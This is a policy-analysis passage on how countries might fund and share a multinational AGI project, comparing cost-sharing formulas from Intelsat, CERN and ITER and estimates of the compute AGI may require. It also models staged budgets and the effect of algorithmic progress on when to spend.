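The $1 trillion figure comes from Forethought's remark that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost that much by the end of the decade. It makes more sense as the price of a cluster, like Aschenbrenner's figure, because if a 100-day run on equipment that lasts four years had an amortized cost of $1 trillion, the equipment would cost almost $15 trillion. Forethought also wanted the project's runs to be perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as they would be otherwise. The US share would be about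 1.9% of a year's GDP for a $1 trillion project and 19% for a $10 trillion project.

Under the proposed voting rules, major decisions, such as when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves out the second condition. Suppose companies buy the whole 23%, which then carries no votes, and the reserved 10% carries none either. If the two-thirds applies only to voting equity, the US has 78% of the votes and can make every major decision alone. If it applies to all equity, the US and the other founders together hold 67%, barely enough to pass a decision, so nearly any founder could block one. The treaty therefore needs the founders' condition to give the allies the influence they are paying for.

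The reserved equity compensates countries for not training frontier models of their own. India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would receive about 0.9% of the project, which would cost the other owners about $9 billion. Free-riding is a bigger risk with the 23% than with the reserved equity. Forethought did not set a price for the later stages, and if the price stays at cost, a government or company does best to buy in only after the project has succeeded, leaving the founders with all the early risk. Charging later buyers more would fix this and raise more money.

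The US would also host half the computing. To stop the US from seizing the data centers after AGI arrives, Forethought proposed giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. The model's weights would also be encrypted and divided among the founders. These measures protect the smaller investors, but if one leader could use a kill switch alone, a country that had paid 2% of the bill could threaten to stop the project.

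### Paying by use, by income or by fixed share

The original Intelsat tied each member's share to how much it used the satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how negotiators estimated use from international telephone traffic in 1964 and also counted long-distance domestic calls, which helped bring the US to 60.1% of the votes. The US could never fall below 50.5%, but important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5%. For budgets, contracts and some other matters, that 12.5% fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the US at 40% of the votes, however much it used the system.

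Paying by use discourages free-riding, since a member that wants more service has to pay for it. It is harder to apply to AGI, because most of the cost comes before there is anything to use. Negotiators would need a measure to replace telephone traffic, and the obvious candidate is the AI computing capacity in each country. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the US and 79,000 for the rest of the G7. Those counts cover only part of the world's chips, but at that ratio the US would pay 93% of the cost of a G7 project and have 93% of the votes, which would give the other members little reason to join.

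CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as later amended, bases each member's contribution on its average net national income over the latest three years with available statistics. The member states' Council can cap any country's percentage and reduce the bill for poorer members. According to CERN, Germany pays 20.4%, the UK 15.1% and France 13.0% of the 2026 total of about 1.23 billion Swiss francs.

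Each of CERN's 25 member states has one vote, though Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia. A budget needs approval from two-thirds of the members voting, so the 17 smallest contributors, which pay 23% of the total, could pass one against the eight that pay 77%. Large members may tolerate that when the whole organization costs less than two billion dollars a year, but the US Congress seems unlikely to accept it for a project costing hundreds of billions.

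ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, divides its costs into fixed shares. Europe, the host, pays 45.6% of construction costs, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the US pay 9.1% each. Once the machine is running, Europe's share falls to 34%, the US and Japan pay 13% each, and the others pay 10% each. Every member gets all the scientific results and intellectual property, whatever it paid.

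The next table shows what the US would owe for a $1 trillion project under each formula. The CERN and ITER rows assume that the members are the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal and that the US is the host. The CERN row uses GDP instead of net national income.

| Formula | US pays | Everyone else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, with the reserved 10% free | $578 billion | $422 billion |
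| Intelsat, using AI computing in the G7 | about $930 billion | about $70 billion |
| CERN | about $600 billion | about $400 billion |
| ITER | $456 billion | $544 billion |

ITER's formula is the cheapest for the US, but it could not work with these members because some of their economies are too small to bear an equal share. The other eight would each owe $68 billion, which is more than a quarter of New Zealand's annual GDP.

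Host countries can also get some of their money back through contracts. CERN tracks whether companies in each member state win a fair share of CERN's spending. For supply contracts in the year to February 2027, *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists the two hosts, France and Switzerland, as "well balanced", and the two largest contributors, Germany and the UK, as "poorly balanced". Italy and Spain are also well balanced, so hosting is only part of the explanation. The host of an AI project would gain construction work, power plants and physical control of the chips, but much of the hardware money would go to Nvidia and its suppliers wherever the data centers were built.

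### Members that leave and costs that rise

A CERN member loses its vote only when its arrears exceed what it owes for the current and previous years combined. In a four-year project with equal annual payments, a member could pay nothing for two years and still vote. The rules on leaving are stricter. No member could withdraw until the convention had been in force for seven years, and then it had to stay until the end of the following financial year. Every budget in the earlier sections covers less than seven years, so a similar clause would, at least on paper, bind members for the whole of an AGI project.

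CERN also has a good way to handle countries that wait to join. They pay a special contribution toward equipment it has already bought, which reduces the other members' bills. Forethought's proposal could apply the same rule to later buyers. But CERN has to publish its results or make them generally available, so countries can use them without joining. An AGI project that published its model weights would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

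The UK took part in ITER through Euratom, the European nuclear body, and stopped when it left Euratom after Brexit. Europe's share of the cost is still 45.6%, so the remaining European countries cover the UK's part and the other six members pay no more than before. If the EU joined an AGI coalition as a single member, the other members would be protected in the same way if a country left the EU.

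Who pays for an overrun depends mainly on whether members owe money or components. About nine-tenths of ITER's contributions are in kind, which means members deliver finished components, systems or buildings. A member that has promised a magnet has to deliver it even if the price doubles, so the overrun falls on its taxpayers instead of the common budget. Under Forethought's or CERN's formula, members would share the extra cost. If a $1 trillion project ran 50% over, the US would owe another $289 billion under Forethought's split. Forethought's proposal has no rule for a member that refuses to pay its share. CERN's Council can set a spending limit for the first years of a program, and any participating country can then veto an increase.

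ITER's record illustrates some drawbacks of payment in kind. The total cost is hard to state because, as ITER notes, the same component costs different amounts to make in different countries. A project whose members supply most of the parts also still needs cash to pay a central staff and assemble those parts. In 2023, ITER received €541 million in cash and €82 million in kind, though one year's accounts may not reflect the split over the project's lifetime. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) reported that ITER had revised its schedule and cost estimates upward several times since 2007, but this alone does not show that in-kind payment was to blame.

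Chips are less suited to payment in kind than magnets are, because they lose value while the project waits for them. If a member promises 100,000 H100-equivalents at $30,000 each, its contribution is worth $3 billion. If a dollar buys 25% more computing power each year, delivering them two years late reduces that value to $1.9 billion. A fair agreement would credit members for computing power at its market price on the day of delivery. Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that manages Europe's part of ITER, points out that in-kind contributions don't depend on exchange rates, but a European government that had to buy its chips from Nvidia in dollars would still be exposed to them.

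### Splitting $500 billion between the EU, Canada and Australia

The table divides Leicht's $500 billion among the three members of his core coalition by GDP, using round figures of $21 trillion for the EU, $2.3 trillion for Canada and $1.8 trillion for Australia.

| | Share of combined GDP | Four-year bill | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 84% | $418 billion | $105 billion |
| Canada | 9% | $46 billion | $11 billion |
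| Australia | 7% | $36 billion | $9 billion |

Each member of Leicht's project would pay about 0.5% of its GDP every year for four years, a little more than the Manhattan Project's peak share. Stan (2026), in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*, reports that Canada's fund to help companies pay for AI computing has grown to C$1 billion. Canada's share of Leicht's project over the four years would be roughly 60 times that amount. The fund will also pay companies more if they use computing owned and run in Canada, a preference that would be awkward in a joint project funded mostly by Europe.

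A voting rule like Intelsat's, in which the largest member needs some outside support for important decisions, would suit the EU, Canada and Australia better than allocating votes by contribution or giving each member one vote. If votes are proportional to contributions, the EU has 84% of them and Canada and Australia have no say. If each of the three has one vote, Canada and Australia can outvote the EU while paying 16% of the bill, and under CERN's two-thirds rule they could pass the budget. If the 27 EU countries vote separately, they have 27 of the 29 votes.

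The project could survive the loss of either Canada or Australia. If both left, the EU's bill would rise by a fifth, from $418 billion to $500 billion. Losing Germany would be worse, since its share of the EU's portion is about $100 billion, more than Canada and Australia would pay together. If the UK, Japan and South Korea joined, the EU would pay about $300 billion. If they stayed out but could buy the finished model cheaply, they would avoid contributing and the EU would pay more. The coalition could charge outsiders more for access, but a high price would push them back toward American models, and Leicht wanted allies as well as customers.

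### Proposals that leave the shares open

Other multinational proposals give much less detail on who would pay. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) suggested that middle powers merge their national AI efforts into one company, as European governments did with aircraft. They gave no total cost or formula for sharing it. Their only budget is for a three-month pilot with ten people and 100,000 hours of chip time (worth about $150,000). If the chips were H100s running at 40% utilization, they would provide less than 1% of the compute used to train GPT-4. They estimated that training a leading model would cost $2 billion, but advised the company to start by building demand for existing open models.

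Tan and colleagues wanted "no permanent national quotas for contributions", so that politicians could not treat the company as a source of guaranteed work for their own industries. But they blamed ITER's delays on unsteady political and financial commitments. Without permanent quotas, governments can renegotiate their shares whenever money is short, and the proposal doesn't resolve this tension.

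AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* would almost entirely avoid a common budget. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organizations, wants its partners to train a shared model on their own computers and exchange only the model's weights. Each partner would pay for its own computing, keep its data and be free to make its own version of the resulting model. The project page gives no total cost or national shares. A frontier-scale effort could start in summer 2027 at the earliest, if enough compute, data and capital are available. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* lists funding as one of four obstacles. After the May 2026 workshop, the organizers still had to work out fundraising and a legal structure.

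Tapestry's first test, which ended in September 2026, exposed a weakness of in-kind contributions. A site in India had more chips and a better network than its partner in Australia, so it finished its share of the data first and merged only a couple of the Australian site's updates. Separately, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. Adding up the members' chips would therefore overstate what they can do together, at least with the methods Tapestry has tried.

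### Whether frontier training is affordable for "bridge powers"

Abecassis and colleagues made the most optimistic claim about cost. The Paris Peace Forum published their blueprint for "AI bridge powers" in November 2025. These are countries with strong AI research and some computing but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. Abecassis and colleagues wrote that current frontier training costs "remain within the reach of coordinated bridge powers". They suggested a version of CERN's model in which members contribute money, computing, data or staff and receive access in proportion, but gave no percentages.

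*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* proposes that members share the cost of training the model and that each pay for its own inference. It compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. This split limits free-riding, since heavy users of the model would pay for their own use. Leaving inference out of the shared bill would not shrink it very much if the project spent like Anthropic, where serving customers took less than a third of the compute budget.

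The blueprint supports its claim with projections of the cost of a single leading training run and of the hardware in a single leading cluster.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The first row counts only the final run, with hardware at its amortized cost, and excludes staff pay. The second is closer to what a project needs up front, but covers only chips, servers and networking. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledged in a note that neither row is an annual budget and that a leading lab may pay for several such projects a year. They also accepted that staying at the frontier takes continuous research and probably much more investment, but did not estimate what that would cost the group as a whole.

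Bridge powers could easily afford the final training run. If the EU, Canada and Australia split the $6.6 billion for 2028 in proportion to GDP, Canada would pay about $600 million, less than the value of its existing computing fund. But the $6.6 billion excludes most of what a lab spends. Anthropic's compute for purposes other than serving customers cost about $6 billion in the first half of 2026, more than five times the blueprint's estimate for that year's leading run.

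The blueprint's cluster projection is already out of date. If hardware makes up two-thirds of Colossus 2's $47 billion cost, as in the reference budget, that hardware cost about $31 billion, more than five times the blueprint's figure for 2026 and about 1.5 times its figure for 2028. Even if only half of the site works as one cluster, the hardware in that half cost nearly three times the 2026 projection.

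Extending the blueprint's growth rates to 2030 gives $38 billion for a training run and $74 billion for a cluster. Forethought's $1 trillion for about the same date is 26 times the training run figure and 13 times the cluster figure.

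## How much compute AGI might need

The budgets so far were set by extending a trend, taking a share of GDP or matching a rival, not by estimating the compute AGI needs. Researchers have tried to estimate that compute, but their answers vary far more than any other number in the calculation. Published estimates of the training compute range from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, a factor of ten trillion, while plausible chip prices change the cost of a cluster by a factor of two to four.

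### Estimates from the brain

The most influential estimate is Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation went into producing one. Because that question has several reasonable answers, she used six "anchors" and weighted each.

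The table's medians and weights come from a summary by Epoch AI. The last column adjusts the medians for 2026 methods, assuming that algorithmic progress cuts the compute requirement to a third each year.

| Anchor | What it counts | FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight | FLOP, 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% | 1.4 × 10^29 |
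| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% | 1.4 × 10^30 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 4 × 10^31 |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 32 years | 10^37 | 20% | 1.4 × 10^34 |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 1.4 × 10^38 |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is too low. She considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. The horizon is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to its weights helped. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be months for running a company. Training compute rises in proportion to the horizon because the model needs more data to evaluate each change.

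With her weights, the middle of the distribution is near 10^34 FLOP, more compute than anyone could have afforded in 2020. She expected cheaper chips, better methods and growing budgets to make AGI affordable by about 2050.

That date now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI at about 200%. She expected the effective compute behind the best models, which combines hardware, spending and algorithmic progress, to grow 3.6-fold a year. The later estimate is 10.7-fold, and over six years the difference compounds to a factor of almost 700. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date to 2040, partly because she had started to have a lower threshold for transformative AI in mind.

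Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centred model added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would require about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods, and his median date for it was 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth rates into the same model in 2025, the median date moved to 2030.

These revisions corrected how fast developers approach the requirement but didn't test the requirement itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors from the start, and nothing since has shown that a brain's computation is a good guide to what a machine needs. Astral Codex Ten argues that the anchors fit well with how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but concedes that this may be luck. Experience counts most clearly against the lifetime anchor. Converted to 2026 methods, it is slightly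 less than GPT-4's training compute, and developers have exceeded that many times without producing AGI.

### Estimates from text and from trends

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, bases its estimate on scaling laws rather than on the brain. Scaling laws predict how a model's error in guessing the next word falls as training compute grows. The smaller that error, the more text a judge has to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. The estimate is the training compute at which even a careful judge would fail to tell them apart over a chosen length of text, such as that of a scientific paper.

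The result is an upper limit, because a model might do useful research without imitating researchers that well. It is also extremely sensitive to the passage length chosen. Under the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, a passage ten times as long requires about 3 million times as much compute. Anyone using the method to set a budget would have to justify their choice of passage length to within a factor of about two, which seems hard to do.

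Extending current trends gives a single figure. Epoch AI's study of growth to the end of the decade found that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP should be feasible by 2030. This is an estimate of the compute AGI needs only if AGI arrives around 2030. The short-horizon anchor, converted to 2026 methods, is close to the same figure, but this is a coincidence because the two calculations are unrelated.

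### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Most estimates of the compute used in recent training runs come from outsiders, because the labs stopped publishing the figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a rare inside figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, relayed a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores.

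The cluster in the reference budget could do 10^26 FLOP in about 23 hours, at an amortized capital cost of around $60 million. If training compute had grown fourfold a year since Grok 3, the largest training run of December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, at least 50 times as much as a 10^26 FLOP run.

The claim covers only "most" models, and the strongest may be exceptions. In backslashN's thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov used a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5 and guessed 1.5 × 10^27 for a run that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. These are one outsider's guesses, and he was revising earlier ones that had been too high. But even 3 × 10^26 is far below the trend.

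The models are very capable. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours in tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete. Mythos Preview may be one of the models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

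Whether this lowers an estimate of the compute AGI needs depends on how the estimate was made. Someone who thought the best models of 2026 used 10^27 FLOP, and that AGI would take 100 times more, would have estimated 10^29 FLOP. If those models really used 10^26, the same reasoning gives 10^28. Someone who based their estimate on the brain has no reason to change it.

The factor of 100 is the weak point, because nobody knows how to measure it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals, as the Celsius scale does. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on an index may have covered a tenth of the remaining distance to AGI or nearly all of it.

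Compute is a poor substitute for such a measure because different kinds of training have different effects. Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a model to predict text, and developers track it by the model's loss, or prediction error. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of that difference.

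Pretraining loss can also improve without an equal improvement in capability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Progress on measures of capability has not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models could become superhuman AI researchers with more reinforcement learning alone, but they don't say how much compute that would take. If they are right, pretraining would be a small part of a state project's cost, and most of the money would go to reinforcement learning and experiments.

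The disclosure makes it more plausible that AGI would need 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP. It gives little reason to rule out 10^30, since the models Kaplan described are still not AGI. It also concerns Anthropic's secret methods. A government that could not get them would need more compute to train the same model, or would have to pay to repeat the research behind them.

### Which AGI the estimate is for

The estimates differ partly because they define AGI differently. Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive work would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of one able to do a fifth of it. If the more capable AI took 10^29 FLOP, the less capable one would take 10^25, half as much as GPT-4 used.

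Cotra's estimate also depends on the length of the tasks, and moving from the short horizon anchor to the long one multiplies it by 100,000. An AGI that can run a five-year drug program alone may therefore cost far more than one that can finish a week's programming. But few jobs need a single mind to plan for years, since organizations split long projects into shorter ones and pass them between people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guesses that AI needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development, according to Astral Codex Ten.

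The U.S.-China Commission's target, systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, is close to the hardest a government could choose. A government that wanted only a system that excels at AI research could stop scaling much earlier and have that system look for cheaper ways to develop the remaining capabilities. It would then need chips to run thousands of copies of the system, so spending on inference would offset some of the savings on training.

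### The final run and the research before it

All these estimates cover only the final training run. A lab uses most of its research compute for other work, such as running small trials, generating synthetic training data and training models it never releases.

The best evidence is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started with press reports that the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. The reports also listed $1 billion for research compute, but this was one year's share of a larger sum spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, for a total of $2 billion, and added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

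Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released over the following months. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour per GPU. The low figures together give a cost of $130 million, and the high figures give $1.2 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate for all the final runs was about $500 million, or a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute.

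In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they sold shares.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Final runs as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

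These shares are very uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending is a rough estimate for one video model, and without it MiniMax's final-run share falls to about 12%. The final run's share of FLOP is also probably larger than its share of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently than a big run does. Jobs fail, and machines sit idle between them.

Anthropic's newer accounts fit the pattern. Anthropic spent roughly $6 billion in the first half of 2026 on compute that did not serve customers. At the rate OpenAI paid in 2025, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $120 million, so five such runs would account for only a tenth of that spending. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading AI company in 2027 will use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data, and less than 35% for the training runs themselves.

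A follower can skip some of this by copying what worked for others, and Denain and Wu suggest that MiniMax did. Copying wouldn't help a project trying to build AGI first. Some research needs little compute, though. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining and concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not slow such work dramatically. For the improvements that did take significant resources, requirements have doubled every year.

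The reference budget could cover research at OpenAI's ratio if the work were spread over four years. If a final run of 10^28 FLOP is 9.6% of R&D compute, the total is about 10^29 FLOP. Three million H100-equivalents can do 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP in four years, so R&D would take about 70% of their time and leave the rest for inference. Doing the same R&D in one year would take about 8 million H100-equivalents and $250 billion of capital.

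### The budget at ten times less and ten times more

The next table changes the size of the final run and scales the chips, buildings and electricity with it. Staff stays at 3,000 people.

| | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| Chips and networking | $6 billion | $60 billion | $600 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment | $3 billion | $30 billion | $300 billion |
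| Electricity | $0.6 billion | $5.5 billion | $55 billion |
| Staff | $12 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Four-year total | about $22 billion | about $107 billion | about $970 billion |

Most of the small project's cost is salaries. Its cluster would be a fifth the size of Colossus 2, and several middle powers could afford it. The large project would need nearly as many chips as the world is likely to add in 2026, and a buyer of that many probably could not get them for the same $20,000 each. At the trend figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the total cost reaches $1.9 trillion.

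A project could also train for longer instead of buying more chips. The 3 million H100-equivalents in the middle column could finish a run of 10^29 FLOP in about 32 months. Developers avoid runs of that length because better methods appear in the meantime, and because a mistake made in the first month may not be noticed until the end.

### Budgeting when the requirement is unknown

Suppose a government thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI takes 10^27 FLOP, a 50% chance that it takes 10^28, and a 25% chance that it takes 10^29. The budgets for these cases are $22 billion, $107 billion, and $967 billion, so the median budget is $107 billion and the mean is about $300 billion. The 10^29 case accounts for four-fifths of the mean, although it has only a 25% chance of happening.

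A wider spread makes this worse. If the requirement follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the mean is 14 times the median. With a distribution like Cotra's, the mean depends almost entirely on the evolution anchor, which makes it useless for planning. If a treasury asks its advisers for "the expected cost of AGI", their answer will depend almost entirely on what they believe about the least likely cases.

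A government can, however, fund the project in stages and stop if AGI arrives or if the next stage seems unlikely to be worth its cost. It doesn't have to commit in advance to paying whatever AGI costs. The table applies staged funding to the same example, assuming that each stage reuses the equipment from the one before.

| Stage | Extra cost | Chance of needing it | Expected cost | Chance that AGI arrives here |
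|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^27 FLOP | $22 billion | 100% | $22 billion | 25% |
| Up to 10^28 FLOP | $86 billion | 75% | $64 billion | 50% |
| Up to 10^29 FLOP | $860 billion | 25% | $215 billion | 25% |

Building for 10^29 FLOP at the start costs $967 billion in every case, while funding all three stages one at a time has an expected cost of $300 billion. A government that commits in advance to stopping after the second stage would spend at most $107 billion, with an expected cost of $86 billion and a 75% chance of success. Stopping there is the better plan for most governments, unless they think a rival's success would be a disaster worth spending $860 billion to prevent.

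The example overstates the third stage's chance of success, because it assumes that AGI never takes more than 10^29 FLOP. If 10 of the last 25 percentage points of probability belong to requirements above that level, a government that reaches the third stage pays $860 billion for a 60% chance of AGI.

Large data centers take about two years to build, so a government that waits for the results of one stage before ordering the next could add four years to the project. It can avoid part of this delay by securing land and grid connections for the large site early. It can still wait to order the chips, which are two-thirds of the capital cost, until the evidence justifies buying them, by which time they will also be cheaper.

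The harder problem is deciding what evidence would justify releasing the money. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Developers could therefore use results from the first stage to predict the second stage's loss quite well, but a predicted loss doesn't show whether the model will be an AGI. Tests of practical work are more relevant, but the existing ones are becoming too easy for the strongest models. METR judged Mythos Preview to be near the top of what it could measure without new tasks. A staged project would have to fund harder tasks, perhaps research projects that take a skilled team a month, and have them ready before deciding on its second stage.

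## Algorithmic progress and when to spend

Every estimate of the compute needed for AGI assumes the training methods of a particular year. Better methods lower the requirement, so a government might save money by starting later. The saving depends on how fast methods improve, and on whether the government wants to reach a certain level of capability or a certain position relative to its competitors.

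### How researchers measure it

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to measure algorithmic progress. One is to pick a test score and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell across models. The other is to fit an equation linking compute, capability and date to a large set of models.

Epoch AI's 2024 study, long the standard source, covered hundreds of language models and relied mainly on an equation. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. That compounds to a factor of 22,000 from 2012 to 2023, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI has since conceded that the study wrongly assumed all labs had equally good methods at any given date, and that the true rate might be as much as nine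 times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of capability. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so that the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty predicts the model's score. Three families of Meta's Llama models then showed what compute buys by itself, because the small and large models in each family share a training recipe. Ability rose by 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). The best models were also gaining 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by

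e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

so the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

The 0.168 figure is the weak point because the exponent magnifies any error in it. The two older Llama families give a fourfold or fivefold annual fall, and Llama 3.1 gives about 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is from no progress to a 50-fold annual fall.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each score. In the LessWrong discussion, its author answered the objection that a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3, had inflated the result. For scores that don't involve those models, the compute needed still falls 16-fold to 26-fold a year. But these rates are for catching up with a capability that already exists, often by training on a better model's outputs. Nobody has AGI yet, so the slower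 rate for frontier models is more relevant.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the length of the tasks that models can complete and gives a lower figure. The table lists it alongside the others.

| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2.8-fold | Statistical model of language models |
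| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | Length of tasks completed |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Benchmark scores of the best models |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) | Informal best guess for all stages of training |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | Least compute to reach each score |

Estimates disagree partly over what counts as algorithmic progress. Most largely miss reinforcement learning, because labs publish little about how much compute it takes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, but one of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is for the cost of running models, not training them.

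Algorithmic progress may also be speeding up. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If better methods accounted for the whole speedup, a sixfold annual gain would become 36-fold. Some of the speedup probably came from more compute, since Anthropic's spending on it was also growing quickly.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

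Gundlach and colleagues doubted that a long series of inventions could account for a factor of 22,000. They removed individual improvements from small models and found that most had cut the compute needed by less than half, and that all of them together had cut it by less than a factor of ten. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

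Researchers extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 attributed 88% of the progress they could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions may therefore have come from running a few old ones at larger scale.

A government that is thinking of waiting would already be using Transformers, so it couldn't gain again from switching from LSTMs. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a series of ever larger models with the same design improves by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

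*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as conclusive evidence against the usual method, which attributes any gain that compute doesn't explain to algorithms. Epoch AI is less convinced. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Models have also improved recently without much growth in training compute, which fits what Kaplan disclosed about Anthropic's 2026 models. Epoch AI attributes much of this improvement to better training data.

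A sixfold rate is a reasonable central estimate of past progress, but a cautious treasury should plan on two- or threefold.

### The case for waiting

If the cost of a fixed capability fell sixfold a year, one that needs $90 billion of computing equipment today would need $15 billion in a year and $2.5 billion in two. Waiting one month would save about $12 billion. If the cost fell 2.8-fold a year, it would be $32 billion after one year and $11 billion after two. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, which is another reason not to buy them before the project can use them.

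Waiting helps most if AGI needs a lot of compute. A run of 10^29 FLOP with today's methods takes 30 million H100-equivalents and $900 billion of capital. If methods improve sixfold a year, the same result would take about 830,000 H100-equivalents after two years, and a government that had already bought the reference budget's 3 million would need no more. If they improve 2.8-fold a year, it would need 3.75 million, and the extra chips and buildings would cost about $22 billion. This strengthens the case for funding a project in stages, since the most expensive stage comes last and gains the most from better methods.

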